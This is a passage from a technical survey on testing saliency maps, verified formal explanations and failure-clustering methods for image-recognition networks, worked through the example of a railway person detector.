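Researchers still use these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both to detectors, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a newer type of image network. But a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that coarse maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, look more alike before and after randomisation because they have few cells. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022),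 the choice of task and the use of unsigned scores can also cause failures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. The tests are most useful for ruling methods out early, and the weight test requires no training.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores that compare a map with the network's behaviour. For the deletion score, a program blanks out pixels from most to least important according to the map and records the network's output after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. If the map is right, the output falls early and the area is small. For the insertion score, the program starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

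Suppose the detector's "person" score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as the program removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. The area under the score curve is 0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0/2), or about 0.21. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 as meaning that about 27 percent of the pixels must be removed before the network no longer detects the object at all. This interpretation holds only if the output starts near 1. A detection with an initial score of 0.2 will usually get a small area even from a bad map.

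*Beyond aggregate scores* (Florez-Zela, 2026) therefore divides the deletion curve by the initial output. The study tested six networks that recognise whether a driver's eyes are open, using 500 images that all six classified correctly. Insertion was harder to correct. If a network gives nearly the same output for the blurred copy as for the original, restoring pixels can't show whether the explanation is correct. Excluding such images left valid insertion scores for 17.6 to 88.6 percent of the images, depending on the network. Only 49 images had valid scores for all six networks, and 31 of those showed the same person.

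Petsiuk and colleagues reported a deletion score of 0.108 for RISE on one network, compared with 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. RISE also had the best insertion score. However, RISE makes its maps by hiding parts of the image, so it has an advantage in a test that does the same.

The deletion steps can also be too large for the railway detector's images. A person at 200 metres is 36 pixels tall and perhaps 12 wide, or about 430 of the 2 million pixels in a 1,920-by-1,080 image. If the program deletes 1 percent of the pixels at a time, the first step removes about 20,700. A map could therefore highlight the person along with nearly 50 times as much ballast and still score almost perfectly. Developers should use much smaller steps or crop the image first.

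The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a network may classify an oval region restored to a plain background as a balloon. They also found that blurring small regions doesn't remove them effectively, because a good network fills in the missing detail. When Hooker and colleagues instead blanked out a random 90 percent of the pixels in each test photograph, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent. A network trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.5 percent, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on such images.

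### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues built this retraining into a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They rank the pixels in every training and test image by estimated importance, replace a share of the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour, train a new network from scratch, and measure its accuracy. A better ranking makes accuracy fall faster as more pixels are replaced.

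The first test of ROAR used artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information, and a ranking that deliberately placed the 12 useless features highest. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone, which showed that the ranking was bad.

On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on small images. When the researchers removed pixels in the order Integrated Gradients ranked them, highest first, accuracy didn't drop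 until 70 percent were gone. Grad-CAM did much better. It also did slightly better than a method called InputIBA, but smoothing InputIBA's maps closed the gap.

Song, Cha and Seo confirm in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026) that ROAR favours smooth maps. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, because the blur filter has no access to the network. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a variant meant to be fairer. The likely cause is the shape of the removed area. When they removed half of each bird photograph as randomly scattered pixels, retrained networks still identified 71 percent of the birds. When they instead removed one random rectangle of the same total size, retrained networks identified 28 percent, although neither removal used information from a network.

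The evidence that Integrated Gradients is no better than chance is therefore weaker than it seemed in 2018. The method highlights scattered pixels, which score badly in ROAR even if the network used them, so ROAR can't show whether the method's maps are correct.

ROAR has two further drawbacks for certification. It tests newly trained networks, whereas the assessor wants to know about the network installed on the train. The new network can also learn from the positions of the removed pixels, which *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes are an additional cue. For example, if ROAR uses an accurate map to remove every person from the railway images, it leaves person-shaped holes, and a retrained detector can learn to find those.

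### Planting a shortcut

Developers can create a known answer by training a network to rely on a feature they added to the images, as Petsiuk and colleagues did with coloured dots beside fire hydrants. *XAI-Units* (2025) is a benchmark based on unit tests, the small checks with known results that programmers run on code. According to the paper, most metrics can only rank methods against one another because true attributions are unavailable.

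For the railway detector, the developers could add a small white square to the ballast beside every person in a copy of the training data and train a second detector on it. They would then remove the squares from some test images. If the "person" score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the detector relies on the square, and a correct map for an image with a square has to highlight the square. If the score doesn't change, the detector doesn't rely on the square, and the developers have to add a feature that it is more likely to use.

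They should also make maps of the same images with the original detector, which was never trained on squares. An edge detector would highlight the square in both cases because the square has sharp edges. The explainer passes only if it highlights the square for the second detector and not for the original.

A good result applies only to shortcuts like the ones tested. If an explainer finds 20 out of 20 different planted shortcuts, it could still miss up to about 15 percent of similar ones, by the 3/n rule. A square on the ballast is also easy to locate, but high-visibility clothing is harder to notice as a shortcut because developers already expect attribution on the person. They should therefore plant some shortcuts in the colour or texture of people's clothes and check whether a concept method finds them.

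### Stability

Methods that use random samples give a slightly different map on each run. Developers can estimate this variation for RISE. In the earlier example of a network that outputs 0.8 whenever a person's head is visible, a pixel on distant ballast scores 0.4 on average. With 4,000 masks, the standard error of that score is about 0.01, so a difference of 0.01 between two patches of ballast is within sampling error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many masks.

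Florez-Zela made maps of 64 images with three independent sets of 2,048 masks and found that the maps agreed only moderately across sets. Averages can hide this variation. Over three complete runs of RISE on one network, Petsiuk and colleagues found that the average deletion score varied by only 0.0005. An engineer investigating one missed person has only one map, so how much that map would change with different masks matters more than how much the average varies.

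Maps should also change little when the input changes little. At 60 km/h the train moves 1.7 metres between two images, so a person 200 metres away appears less than 1 percent larger in the second, and the two maps should be almost the same. If they differ, the developers should check the detector's scores before concluding that the explainer is wrong, because a large change in the map may be correct when the score also changes sharply, for example from 0.9 to 0.3.

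A stable saliency map can still be wrong. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) computed two metrics while randomising a network layer by layer. Infidelity measures how badly a map predicts changes in the output, and it rose sharply from the second or third layer on. Max-sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, stayed almost the same. A developer who looked only at max-sensitivity would not have noticed that the network was now random.

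### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and the signs of their scores, but nearly all thought the score values could not be compared between methods.

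Krishna and colleagues derived six measures from these answers. One method might rank the railway detector's most important regions as legs (+), torso (+) and platform edge (−), while another ranks them as torso (+), legs (+) and platform edge (+).

| Measure | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share also in the same position | 1/3 |
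| Sign agreement | Share in common with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0/3 |
| Rank correlation | Overall order of selected features | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

Developers who report only feature agreement would call this a perfect match, even though the methods give opposite results on whether the platform edge raises or lowers the score.

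Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tables, text and images. The methods disagreed more on text than on tables, and most rank agreements on news articles were below 0.1. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the regions being scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which score patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

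They then showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. When the explanations disagreed, people chose Kernel SHAP in 67 percent of the pairs that included it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two used a metric such as fidelity. The paper's figure of 86 percent without a principled approach therefore represents only twelve people, but the finding is consistent with interviews by Fresz and colleagues, in which practitioners often chose SHAP because it was easy to use, although they doubted its reliability.

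Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values did for x₁²x₂. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness when methods use similar formulas, because they could share the same errors. For example, Integrated Gradients agreed closely with a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input in all the tests on tabular data. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that explainers agree more. This may make the models easier to work with, but developers who train for agreement can't then present it as independent evidence.

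### When metrics disagree

Disagreement between explanation methods would matter less if a metric could reliably identify the better explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested several metrics on 10,000 small photographs, using one network, four attribution methods and an edge detector.

The ranking of the methods depended on the replacement colour and the order of deletion. Replacing deleted pixels with random colours instead of an average colour changed which method came first. Deleting the least important pixels first should leave the output nearly unchanged if the map is right. This test roughly reversed the ranking and put the edge detector at or near the top. One reason is that painting an edge in an average colour doesn't erase it.

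Rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48. A metric may therefore show that one method is better on average without showing which map to believe for a particular missed person. Tomsett and colleagues limit their conclusions to their own network and advise others to repeat the checks on theirs. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies two of the same checks to newer metrics and notes that even a reliable metric may measure the wrong thing.

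*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) supports the finding and helps to explain it. The paper shows that three common metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argues that this is expected because the metrics test different claims. Suppose the railway detector gives a person a score of 0.9. The score is 0.8 without the head and 0.6 without the torso, but 0.5 for the head alone and 0.1 for the torso alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing a part, so the torso is more important by this metric (a drop of 0.3, against 0.1 for the head). Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, and a smaller drop means a more important part, so here the head is more important (0.4, against 0.8 for the torso).

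The intended use can determine which metric to choose. If the requirement is to detect people whose heads are just visible above a platform, sufficiency is the relevant metric. If the claim is that the detector doesn't need the platform edge, the developers have to remove the edge and measure the drop. Older metrics are still used, and justifying the choice by intended use is not standard practice. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), for example, includes a faithfulness metric that Tomsett and colleagues had found unreliable on their network.

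### What a development team can do now

Developers who try six explainers with four baselines have 24 results to choose from, and one of them will probably show what they hoped to see. They should fix the explainer, baseline, number of samples, test images and acceptance limit before they compute any maps. They should also store the software version and random seeds so that the assessor can repeat the run. Another reason to fix these choices early is that someone with an interest in the outcome can deliberately make explanations misleading.

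For the platform-edge check, the railway developers could first run the weight test and a few planted shortcuts to rule out unsuitable explainers. They could then report the share of attribution on the edge for two explainers and two baselines, along with deletion scores and the effect of painting over the edge. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several metrics. If the results conflict, the report should include all of them rather than an average, because an average of 4 and 20 percent would hide the serious dependence that one explainer detected.

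Fresz and colleagues note that some researchers want every explanation to come with an estimate of its own uncertainty. Simple statistics can provide part of that estimate. Suppose 200 test images come from 20 encounters, and on average 8 percent of the attribution falls on the edge, where the limit is 10 percent. If the standard deviation across encounters is 6 percentage points, the 95 percent interval runs from about 5 to 11 percent, so the developers can't claim that the detector meets the limit. Treating the 200 images as independent would give an interval of about 7 to 9 percent, and the detector would wrongly pass.

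Florez-Zela's study had the same difficulty, with only five people in its test set. Its statistical test can't produce a p-value below 0.0625 with five people, however large the difference between two networks. The study therefore used the explanations for diagnosis and left them out of its pass-or-fail criteria. The railway developers could do the same until they have recorded more encounters, and base acceptance on how many people the detector misses when the platform edge is hidden.

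## Explanations with mathematical guarantees

Painting ballast over the platform edge tests only one replacement for it. The detector might still miss the person if the edge were wet or covered in snow, and nobody can test every possibility. A mathematical proof can cover a whole range of changes at once, and formal explanations depend on such proofs.

A formal explanation is a set of input features that guarantees the output as long as those features keep their values. Other names for it are abductive explanation and sufficient reason. Let f be the network, x the input, S the set of fixed features and ε the largest change allowed in any other feature. S is an explanation if

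f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for i in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all other i

The set of all features always meets this condition, because no feature is then free to change. A useful explanation is also minimal, meaning that releasing any one of its features breaks the guarantee.

Suppose a model has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output is positive when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ exceeds 1.5. At (1, 1, 1), fixing any two inputs keeps the sum at 2 or more, so the output stays positive whatever the third input is. If only one input is fixed, the sum can fall to 1 and the output can change. Any two inputs therefore form a minimal explanation. Shapley values would give all three inputs equal scores because they play identical roles, yet every minimal explanation leaves one out. A reviewer can't conclude that a feature is unimportant just because an explanation omits it.

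### How a verifier finds a proof

A network verifier is a program that takes a network, a range for each input and a property of the output, and tries to prove that the property holds throughout those ranges. It returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) explains that a verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it also never returns "unknown".

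The simplest proofs use intervals. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three inputs and two classes. The second and third inputs are fixed at 1, and the first can be anything from 0 to 1. One neuron computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so its value is between 3 and 5. The same arithmetic for the remaining neurons gives a score of 15 to 22 for the first class and 46 to 55 for the second. The second class always scores higher, so fixing these two inputs is sufficient to guarantee the prediction.

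Intervals are quick to compute but often too wide. If two neurons both output x, which is between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1, because it doesn't track that the two outputs are always equal. Better verifiers pass linear formulas through the network instead of plain intervals. If the bounds are still too wide, they split the problem into cases. A ReLU neuron outputs either zero or its unchanged input, and each case is easier to analyse separately. But 20 neurons that could be in either case produce up to about a million combinations, so in practice verifiers run with a time limit and return "unknown" when it expires.

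### The VeriX algorithm

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, use a verifier to build an explanation one feature at a time.

1. Put the features in order. VeriX alters each pixel separately, measures how much the network's confidence drops, and starts with the pixels that matter least.
2. Free the next feature, together with all those already freed, and ask the verifier whether the output can change.
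3. If the verifier proves that it can't, leave the feature free.
4. Otherwise, fix the feature for the rest of the search and store any counterexample.
5. Continue until every feature has had its turn.

With three inputs in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, the search first frees x₁. It then tries to free x₂ but finds the counterexample (0, 0, 1), so it fixes x₂. It fixes x₃ for the same reason, after finding the counterexample (0, 1, 0). The explanation is x₂ and x₃, while the reverse order gives x₁ and x₂.

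The search order can also change the size of the set. If the model adds 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ instead, a search that begins with x₁ again ends with x₂ and x₃, but one that leaves x₁ until last ends with x₁ alone. Both sets are minimal, but only the second is the smallest possible. Finding the smallest set is usually infeasible for a real network. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that for ReLU networks with n inputs, even finding a set guaranteed to be within a factor of roughly √n of the smallest is computationally intractable in the worst case.

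VeriX's guarantee holds with any sound verifier, but its explanations are only certain to be minimal if the verifier is also complete. When the verifier returns "unknown", VeriX keeps the feature in the explanation, which preserves the guarantee but may be unnecessary. When Wu and colleagues switched to a faster, incomplete verifier for handwritten digits, the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels and the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds.

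The digit network had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and pixels could change by 5 percent of the brightness range. On photographs of traffic signs, with a small convolutional network and pixel changes of only 0.5 percent, VeriX kept 357 of 1,024 pixels and took 14 minutes per image. Visiting the pixels in random order gave larger explanations in both cases.

Anchors, an older method that searches for a sufficient set by sampling, took less than half a minute but kept about 500 pixels or more. Wu and colleagues tested each explanation 1,000 times by replacing the pixels outside the set with parts of other images. The output stayed the same every time for 37 percent of Anchors' explanations for digits and 15 percent of those for traffic signs. Bassan and colleagues used a verifier in their comparison and found that 3 to 25 percent of Anchors' explanations were sufficient, depending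 on the dataset. Anchors is designed to preserve the output only with high probability, which is a weaker requirement than these tests impose, but anyone who reads its explanations as guarantees would usually be wrong.

Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera on its right wing. The network receives a grey image of 27 by 54 pixels and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline, with an average error of about 0.8 metres. Because the output is a distance, VeriX guarantees that the estimate changes by no more than a set amount. With a range of 5 percent, the explanations followed the centreline and the more distant edge line. Some also included an empty patch at the bottom of the image, presumably because the network has to detect that no line is there. In separate timing tests with a range of 3 percent, an explanation took about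 2 minutes for a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons and almost two and a half hours for a small convolutional network.

### Larger networks and faster searches

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, which saves time by checking many pixels at once. It tries to free half of the remaining pixels together and divides the group again if the proof fails. This and a better order for the checks cut the time needed to explain digits by up to 90 percent. A new way of ranking the pixels made explanations for traffic signs up to 38 percent smaller.

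Pixels that pass separate, parallel tests can't always be freed together. In the three-input model, each input passes by itself, but freeing two can change the output. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), from a collaboration that includes Airbus, avoids this problem by limiting the combined effect of the freed pixels. The verifier's linear formulas give the most that changing each pixel could help a rival class. For each rival, the total over the freed pixels must stay within the correct class's guaranteed lead. In the paper's example, the leads over two rivals are 10 and 20. Changing three pixels could help the first rival by at most 2, 7 and 3, and the second by at most 8, 4 and 3. Freeing the first and third pixels gives totals of 5 and 11, which are within the leads. Freeing the second as well would bring the first total to 12, so it stays fixed.

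For one traffic-sign network, FAME produced explanations with an average of 322 features in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds for 338 features. Unlike VeriX+'s explanations, FAME's aren't guaranteed to be minimal. Adding a proof of minimality raised FAME's time to 138 seconds, so most of its speed comes from omitting that proof. Omitting it is reasonable for the safety argument, because the guarantee about the output doesn't depend on minimality.

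Bassan and colleagues shrink the network instead. They merge neurons that behave similarly and widen the output ranges enough to contain every output of the original, so that a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. If a proof fails because the merged network is too coarse, they split some neurons again. This cut the running time by 36 to 56 percent, although each traffic sign image still took nearly three hours.

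*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes FaVeX, a tool that reuses work from one verification query to the next. A near-miss found for one set of free pixels is a good place to look for a counterexample when one more pixel becomes free. FaVeX was up to 16 times as fast as a VeriX+-style search on small networks, and it also ran on a network with about 230,000 ReLU activations.

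| Tool | Network and images | Allowed change | Pixels kept | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | Two layers of 10 neurons, digits | 5% | 181 of 784 | 3 minutes |
| VeriX | Small convolutional network, traffic signs | 0.5% | 357 of 1,024 | 14 minutes |
| FaVeX | Two layers of 50 neurons, digits | 20% | 83 of 784 | 48 seconds |
| FaVeX | 230,000 activations, digits | 25% | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |
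| FaVeX | 230,000 activations, small photographs | 6% | 733 of 1,024 | 109 minutes |

The results for the largest network are averages over only three images, and its developers had trained it specifically to be easy to verify. Its explanations are also too big to be of much use. Of the 457 pixels kept for a digit, FaVeX found counterexamples for 207. The verifier ran out of time on the other 249 or so, so nobody knows whether they matter. FaVeX reports the two groups separately, but the guarantee requires both to stay fixed.

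FAME produced explanations for a residual network, a more modern design in which some connections skip layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. FAME took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor and freed an average of 476 of 1,024 pixels in its main stage. The figure given for the complete procedure is only 241, although the later steps should free more pixels, so the size of these explanations is unclear. By either figure, more than half of the image stays fixed.

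The railway camera's images have about 2 million pixels. At one second per question, freeing the pixels one by one would take 24 days per image, and questions about a full-size detector would take much longer. The developers could group pixels into patches or crop the image around one person. They could also verify a small network that only has to confirm or reject the main detector's boxes, but a proof about that network would not cover people for whom the main detector draws no box.

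### Guarantees that hold with high probability

The strict definition lets a single bizarre combination of pixel values force another feature into the explanation. Probabilistic explanations tolerate a few such cases. In the definition that Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use, S is sufficient at level δ if

P(f(z) = f(x) | z has the same values as x in S) ≥ δ

where z is a random input from a chosen distribution. In the three-input model, suppose x₁ is fixed at 1 and the other two are coin flips. The output changes only if both are 0, which has a probability of 1/4. One input is therefore sufficient at δ = 0.75, while certainty takes two.

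*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) shows that an explanation at a level of 0.999999 can need arbitrarily fewer features than one that guarantees the output with certainty, even for a model that only adds up weighted inputs. For example, take 1,000 binary inputs, all equal to 1, and a model whose output is positive when more than 400 of them are 1. Certainty requires fixing 401 inputs. But if fair coin flips set all 1,000 inputs, more than 400 will almost always be 1, so at a level of 0.999999 no inputs need to be fixed and the explanation is empty.

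The probability depends on the input distribution. If x₂ and x₃ always have the same value, they are both 0 half the time, and fixing x₁ gives a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.75. Treating neighbouring pixels as independent, as SHAP often does, could therefore give a badly wrong probability for real images. A safety engineer also cares about rare cases, which a probabilistic explanation may ignore.

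Finding a small set is no easier. Developers can estimate the probability for a given set by sampling, and 300 samples without a change in the output support a level of 0.99 by the 3/n rule. But according to *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), even approximating the smallest set is intractable for neural networks, and the search that Anchors uses has no guarantee of coming close. Fixing another feature can also lower the probability, which complicates the search. Suppose the output is positive unless x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. If a coin flip sets each feature, the output is positive 75 percent of the time. At the input (1, 1), fixing x₁ = 1 reduces this to 50 percent.

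Bassan and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the probability is averaged over all inputs. They also prove that a minimal set is then quick to find for any model if a fixed dataset serves as the distribution. Such a set describes the model's general behaviour but covers only the examples in the dataset. It suits tables, where a column always has the same meaning, better than railway images, where a person can appear anywhere.

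### What the proof covers

A strict formal explanation proves only that, for a given network and image, the output stays the same if the fixed pixels keep their exact values and the others change by no more than ε. If the developers compress the network for the train's computer, they have to repeat the proof.

The output may still be wrong, since VeriX explains errors in the same way as correct answers. The fixed pixels may also be the wrong ones to rely on. If the railway detector has learned to find yellow jackets, a verifier could validly prove that the jacket's pixels are sufficient.

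The result also depends on the chosen range ε. For one digit, Wu and colleagues found that a range of 1 percent left every pixel free, so the explanation was empty, while larger ranges fixed more and more of the image. Few real changes fit within these ranges. As the train moves forward, a pixel at the edge of a dark coat can switch from coat to bright embankment, a change of far more than 5 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that their taxiing result covers modest changes in brightness caused by the weather. But such changes also affect the pixels that the proof holds fixed, so the proof would cover them only if the explanation were empty.

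Developers can often learn more from a verifier by choosing the free pixels themselves. For the platform-edge check, they could free all the pixels of the edge over the full brightness range, fix the rest, and check whether the "person" score can fall below the detection threshold. This takes one query per image instead of thousands. A proof that it cannot would cover snow, water, paint and anything else confined to those pixels, which no attribution map or painted test image can do. A counterexample is harder to interpret, because it may be a pattern of coloured dots never seen on a real platform. The developers would then have to check whether any realistic change to the edge has the same effect.

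## Finding the causes of failures and repairing them

A verifier can check a cause that somebody already suspects, such as the platform edge. After a series of test runs, though, the railway developers may have 300 images in which the detector missed a person, without suspecting any cause. Few people could look through 300 attribution maps, one per image, and notice that forty of them have something in common. Developers therefore usually start diagnosis by sorting the failures into groups, ideally with one cause each.

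### Grouping failures

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a method developed with the car-sensor maker IEE. HUDD is based on the idea that failures with the same cause involve the same neurons.

1. For each failed test image, use layer-wise relevance propagation to score the neurons in every layer. The scores in one layer form a heat map of neurons instead of pixels.
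2. In each layer, compute the distance between every two heat maps.
3. Start with every image in a cluster of its own and keep merging the clusters that are most alike. Choose the number of clusters beyond which further splitting gains little, and keep the layer with the tightest clusters.
4. Look at a few images from each cluster, work out what they have in common, and judge how likely and how dangerous that situation is.
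5. Collect new images, select those closest to the clusters, and label only these.
6. Duplicate selected images until every cluster has the same number, add them to the original training data, and retrain.

The tests covered six networks. Four were for products under development at IEE and recognise gaze direction, closed eyes, head position and points on the face. The other two recognise traffic signs and eyeglasses. HUDD found 14 to 20 clusters for five of the networks and 71 for the face-point network. An engineer who looks at five images per cluster therefore sees between 1.5 and 23 percent of the failures.

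The gaze network's clusters had different causes. In some, the pupil was barely visible. In others, the eye was looking almost exactly along the boundary between two directions. In another, the eye was looking at the middle, but the network had no class for that direction. More training images can help with the boundary cases, but engineers can fix the last problem only by adding a class.

Relevance propagation needs access to the network's internals, which a manufacturer may not have if it buys a finished detector. SAFE, described in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022), needs only the failed images. It passes them through VGG-16, a network trained on everyday photographs, and reduces the result to 256 numbers per image. The DBSCAN algorithm then groups the images by density. It marks an image as a core point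 if enough other images are within a set distance, joins neighbouring core points into a cluster, and leaves out isolated images as noise. A cluster can therefore have any shape, such as a long chain of images that get gradually darker. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) report in *SAFE* that the grouping took at most 3.5 minutes, compared with 16 to 65 minutes for HUDD.

Many of the test images came from simulators, so the researchers knew the exact head angle or eye opening in each. They counted a cluster as explanatory if its images were much more alike in some risky property than the failures as a whole, and their average was near a value the researchers had listed as risky. Over ten runs, a median of 86 percent of SAFE's clusters passed for gaze, 100 percent for closed eyes and 90 percent for head position. HUDD's figures were 86, 57 and 88 percent.

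Neither set of default choices was the best. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 combinations of features, projections and clustering algorithms on failures with deliberately introduced causes, such as blur, noise and darkness. One of the best combinations used VGG-16 for features, UMAP for projection and DBSCAN for clustering. On average, 94.3 percent of the images in a cluster had the same cause, and 96.7 percent of the causes had at least one cluster made up almost entirely of images with that cause. UMAP helped because it pulls near neighbours together.

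Heat maps did worse than general image features. A blurred image is blurred everywhere, but its heat map depends on which part of the image the network used, so two blurred images can end up in different clusters. For the railway detector, general features would probably be better at grouping failures caused by fog or a wet lens.

Rare causes are harder to find. The combination above found every cause that accounted for more than 18 percent of a network's failures, but only 85 percent of the rarer ones. If 5 of the 300 missed people were sitting in wheelchairs, DBSCAN might treat all five as noise, so the developers should also look through the images that belong to no cluster. Before clustering, they should crop each image around the missed person, because VGG-16 would otherwise mainly group the images by scenery. The networks in these studies mostly received images already cropped to an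 eye, a face or a sign.

### Groups with names

In HUDD and SAFE, a person has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) gave this task to software, which has to find sentences that describe the conditions in which a vision model performs badly. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses written reports and patient data to describe the failures of medical image classifiers. It looks for attributes whose presence is associated with a much higher error rate. *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups failures by the scores of a concept bottleneck model, so each group comes with concept names, although leakage can make these misleading.

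Object detectors are more difficult because one image can contain both correct and missed objects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, a project at Apple, start with guesses. A language model lists conditions that might make the task hard, and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describes regions of the dataset to suggest more. The vision-language model then answers "yes" or "no" to whether each object meets a condition. If its internal scores for the two answers are a and b, the object gets a matching score of

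c = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

A condition counts as a cause of failure if errors become more frequent as its score c rises. Suppose the condition is "a person partly hidden by a signal post". If the railway detector misses 10 percent of the people with scores around 0.55 and 45 percent of those with scores around 0.95, the slope is 0.35/0.4, or about 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.2 that Zhang and colleagues use. They rejected the plausible condition "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent trend.

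For the evaluation, three researchers defined 21 groups of detector failures, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking examples of these and of similar groups for another task. GH-ESD proposed 102 groups. Of these, 74 percent matched a known group, and they covered 90 percent of the known groups. HiBug2, an older method that combines tags such as "bicycle" and "hidden", proposed 3,666 groups. Of these, 36 percent matched a known group, and they covered 71 percent of the known groups.

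These results probably overstate how well GH-ESD finds unforeseen failures. Before the test, the researchers removed all errors that didn't belong to one of their known groups, so the test contained no unforeseen failures. When the method picked the ten best examples of each group, 62 percent were right using guesses made from the task description alone, 21 percent using guesses made from the images, and 73 percent using both. GH-ESD is therefore best at confirming failures that a language model can suggest without seeing the data, and a good hazard analysis may already list many of these. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the list of guesses may be incomplete and that a dataset with few examples of a failure may not reveal it.

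*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) tries to go beyond existing data by using a larger model to generate test questions for a smaller one. The larger model also catalogues the smaller model's weaknesses in groups, each with a severity score and the questions that trigger it. Railway developers who borrowed this idea would have to base the severity scores on their hazard analysis, since a model has no information about how fast the train will be going.

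### Finding shortcuts across a dataset

A shortcut produces correct answers on the test set, so the failures may contain no sign of it, and developers have to look at the successes too. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) does this with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the attribution maps of all images in a class. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

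SpRAy first computes how similar every two maps are. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives one formula for the similarity of maps hᵢ and hⱼ:

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

With σ = 1, two maps at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and two at a distance of 3 have a similarity of 0.01. The program treats the maps as points joined by links of these strengths and computes numbers called eigenvalues from the links. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of separate groups. For example, if four maps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between them, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. In real data the first few eigenvalues are only close to zero, and counting those before a large jump, called the eigengap, gives an estimate of the number of groups.

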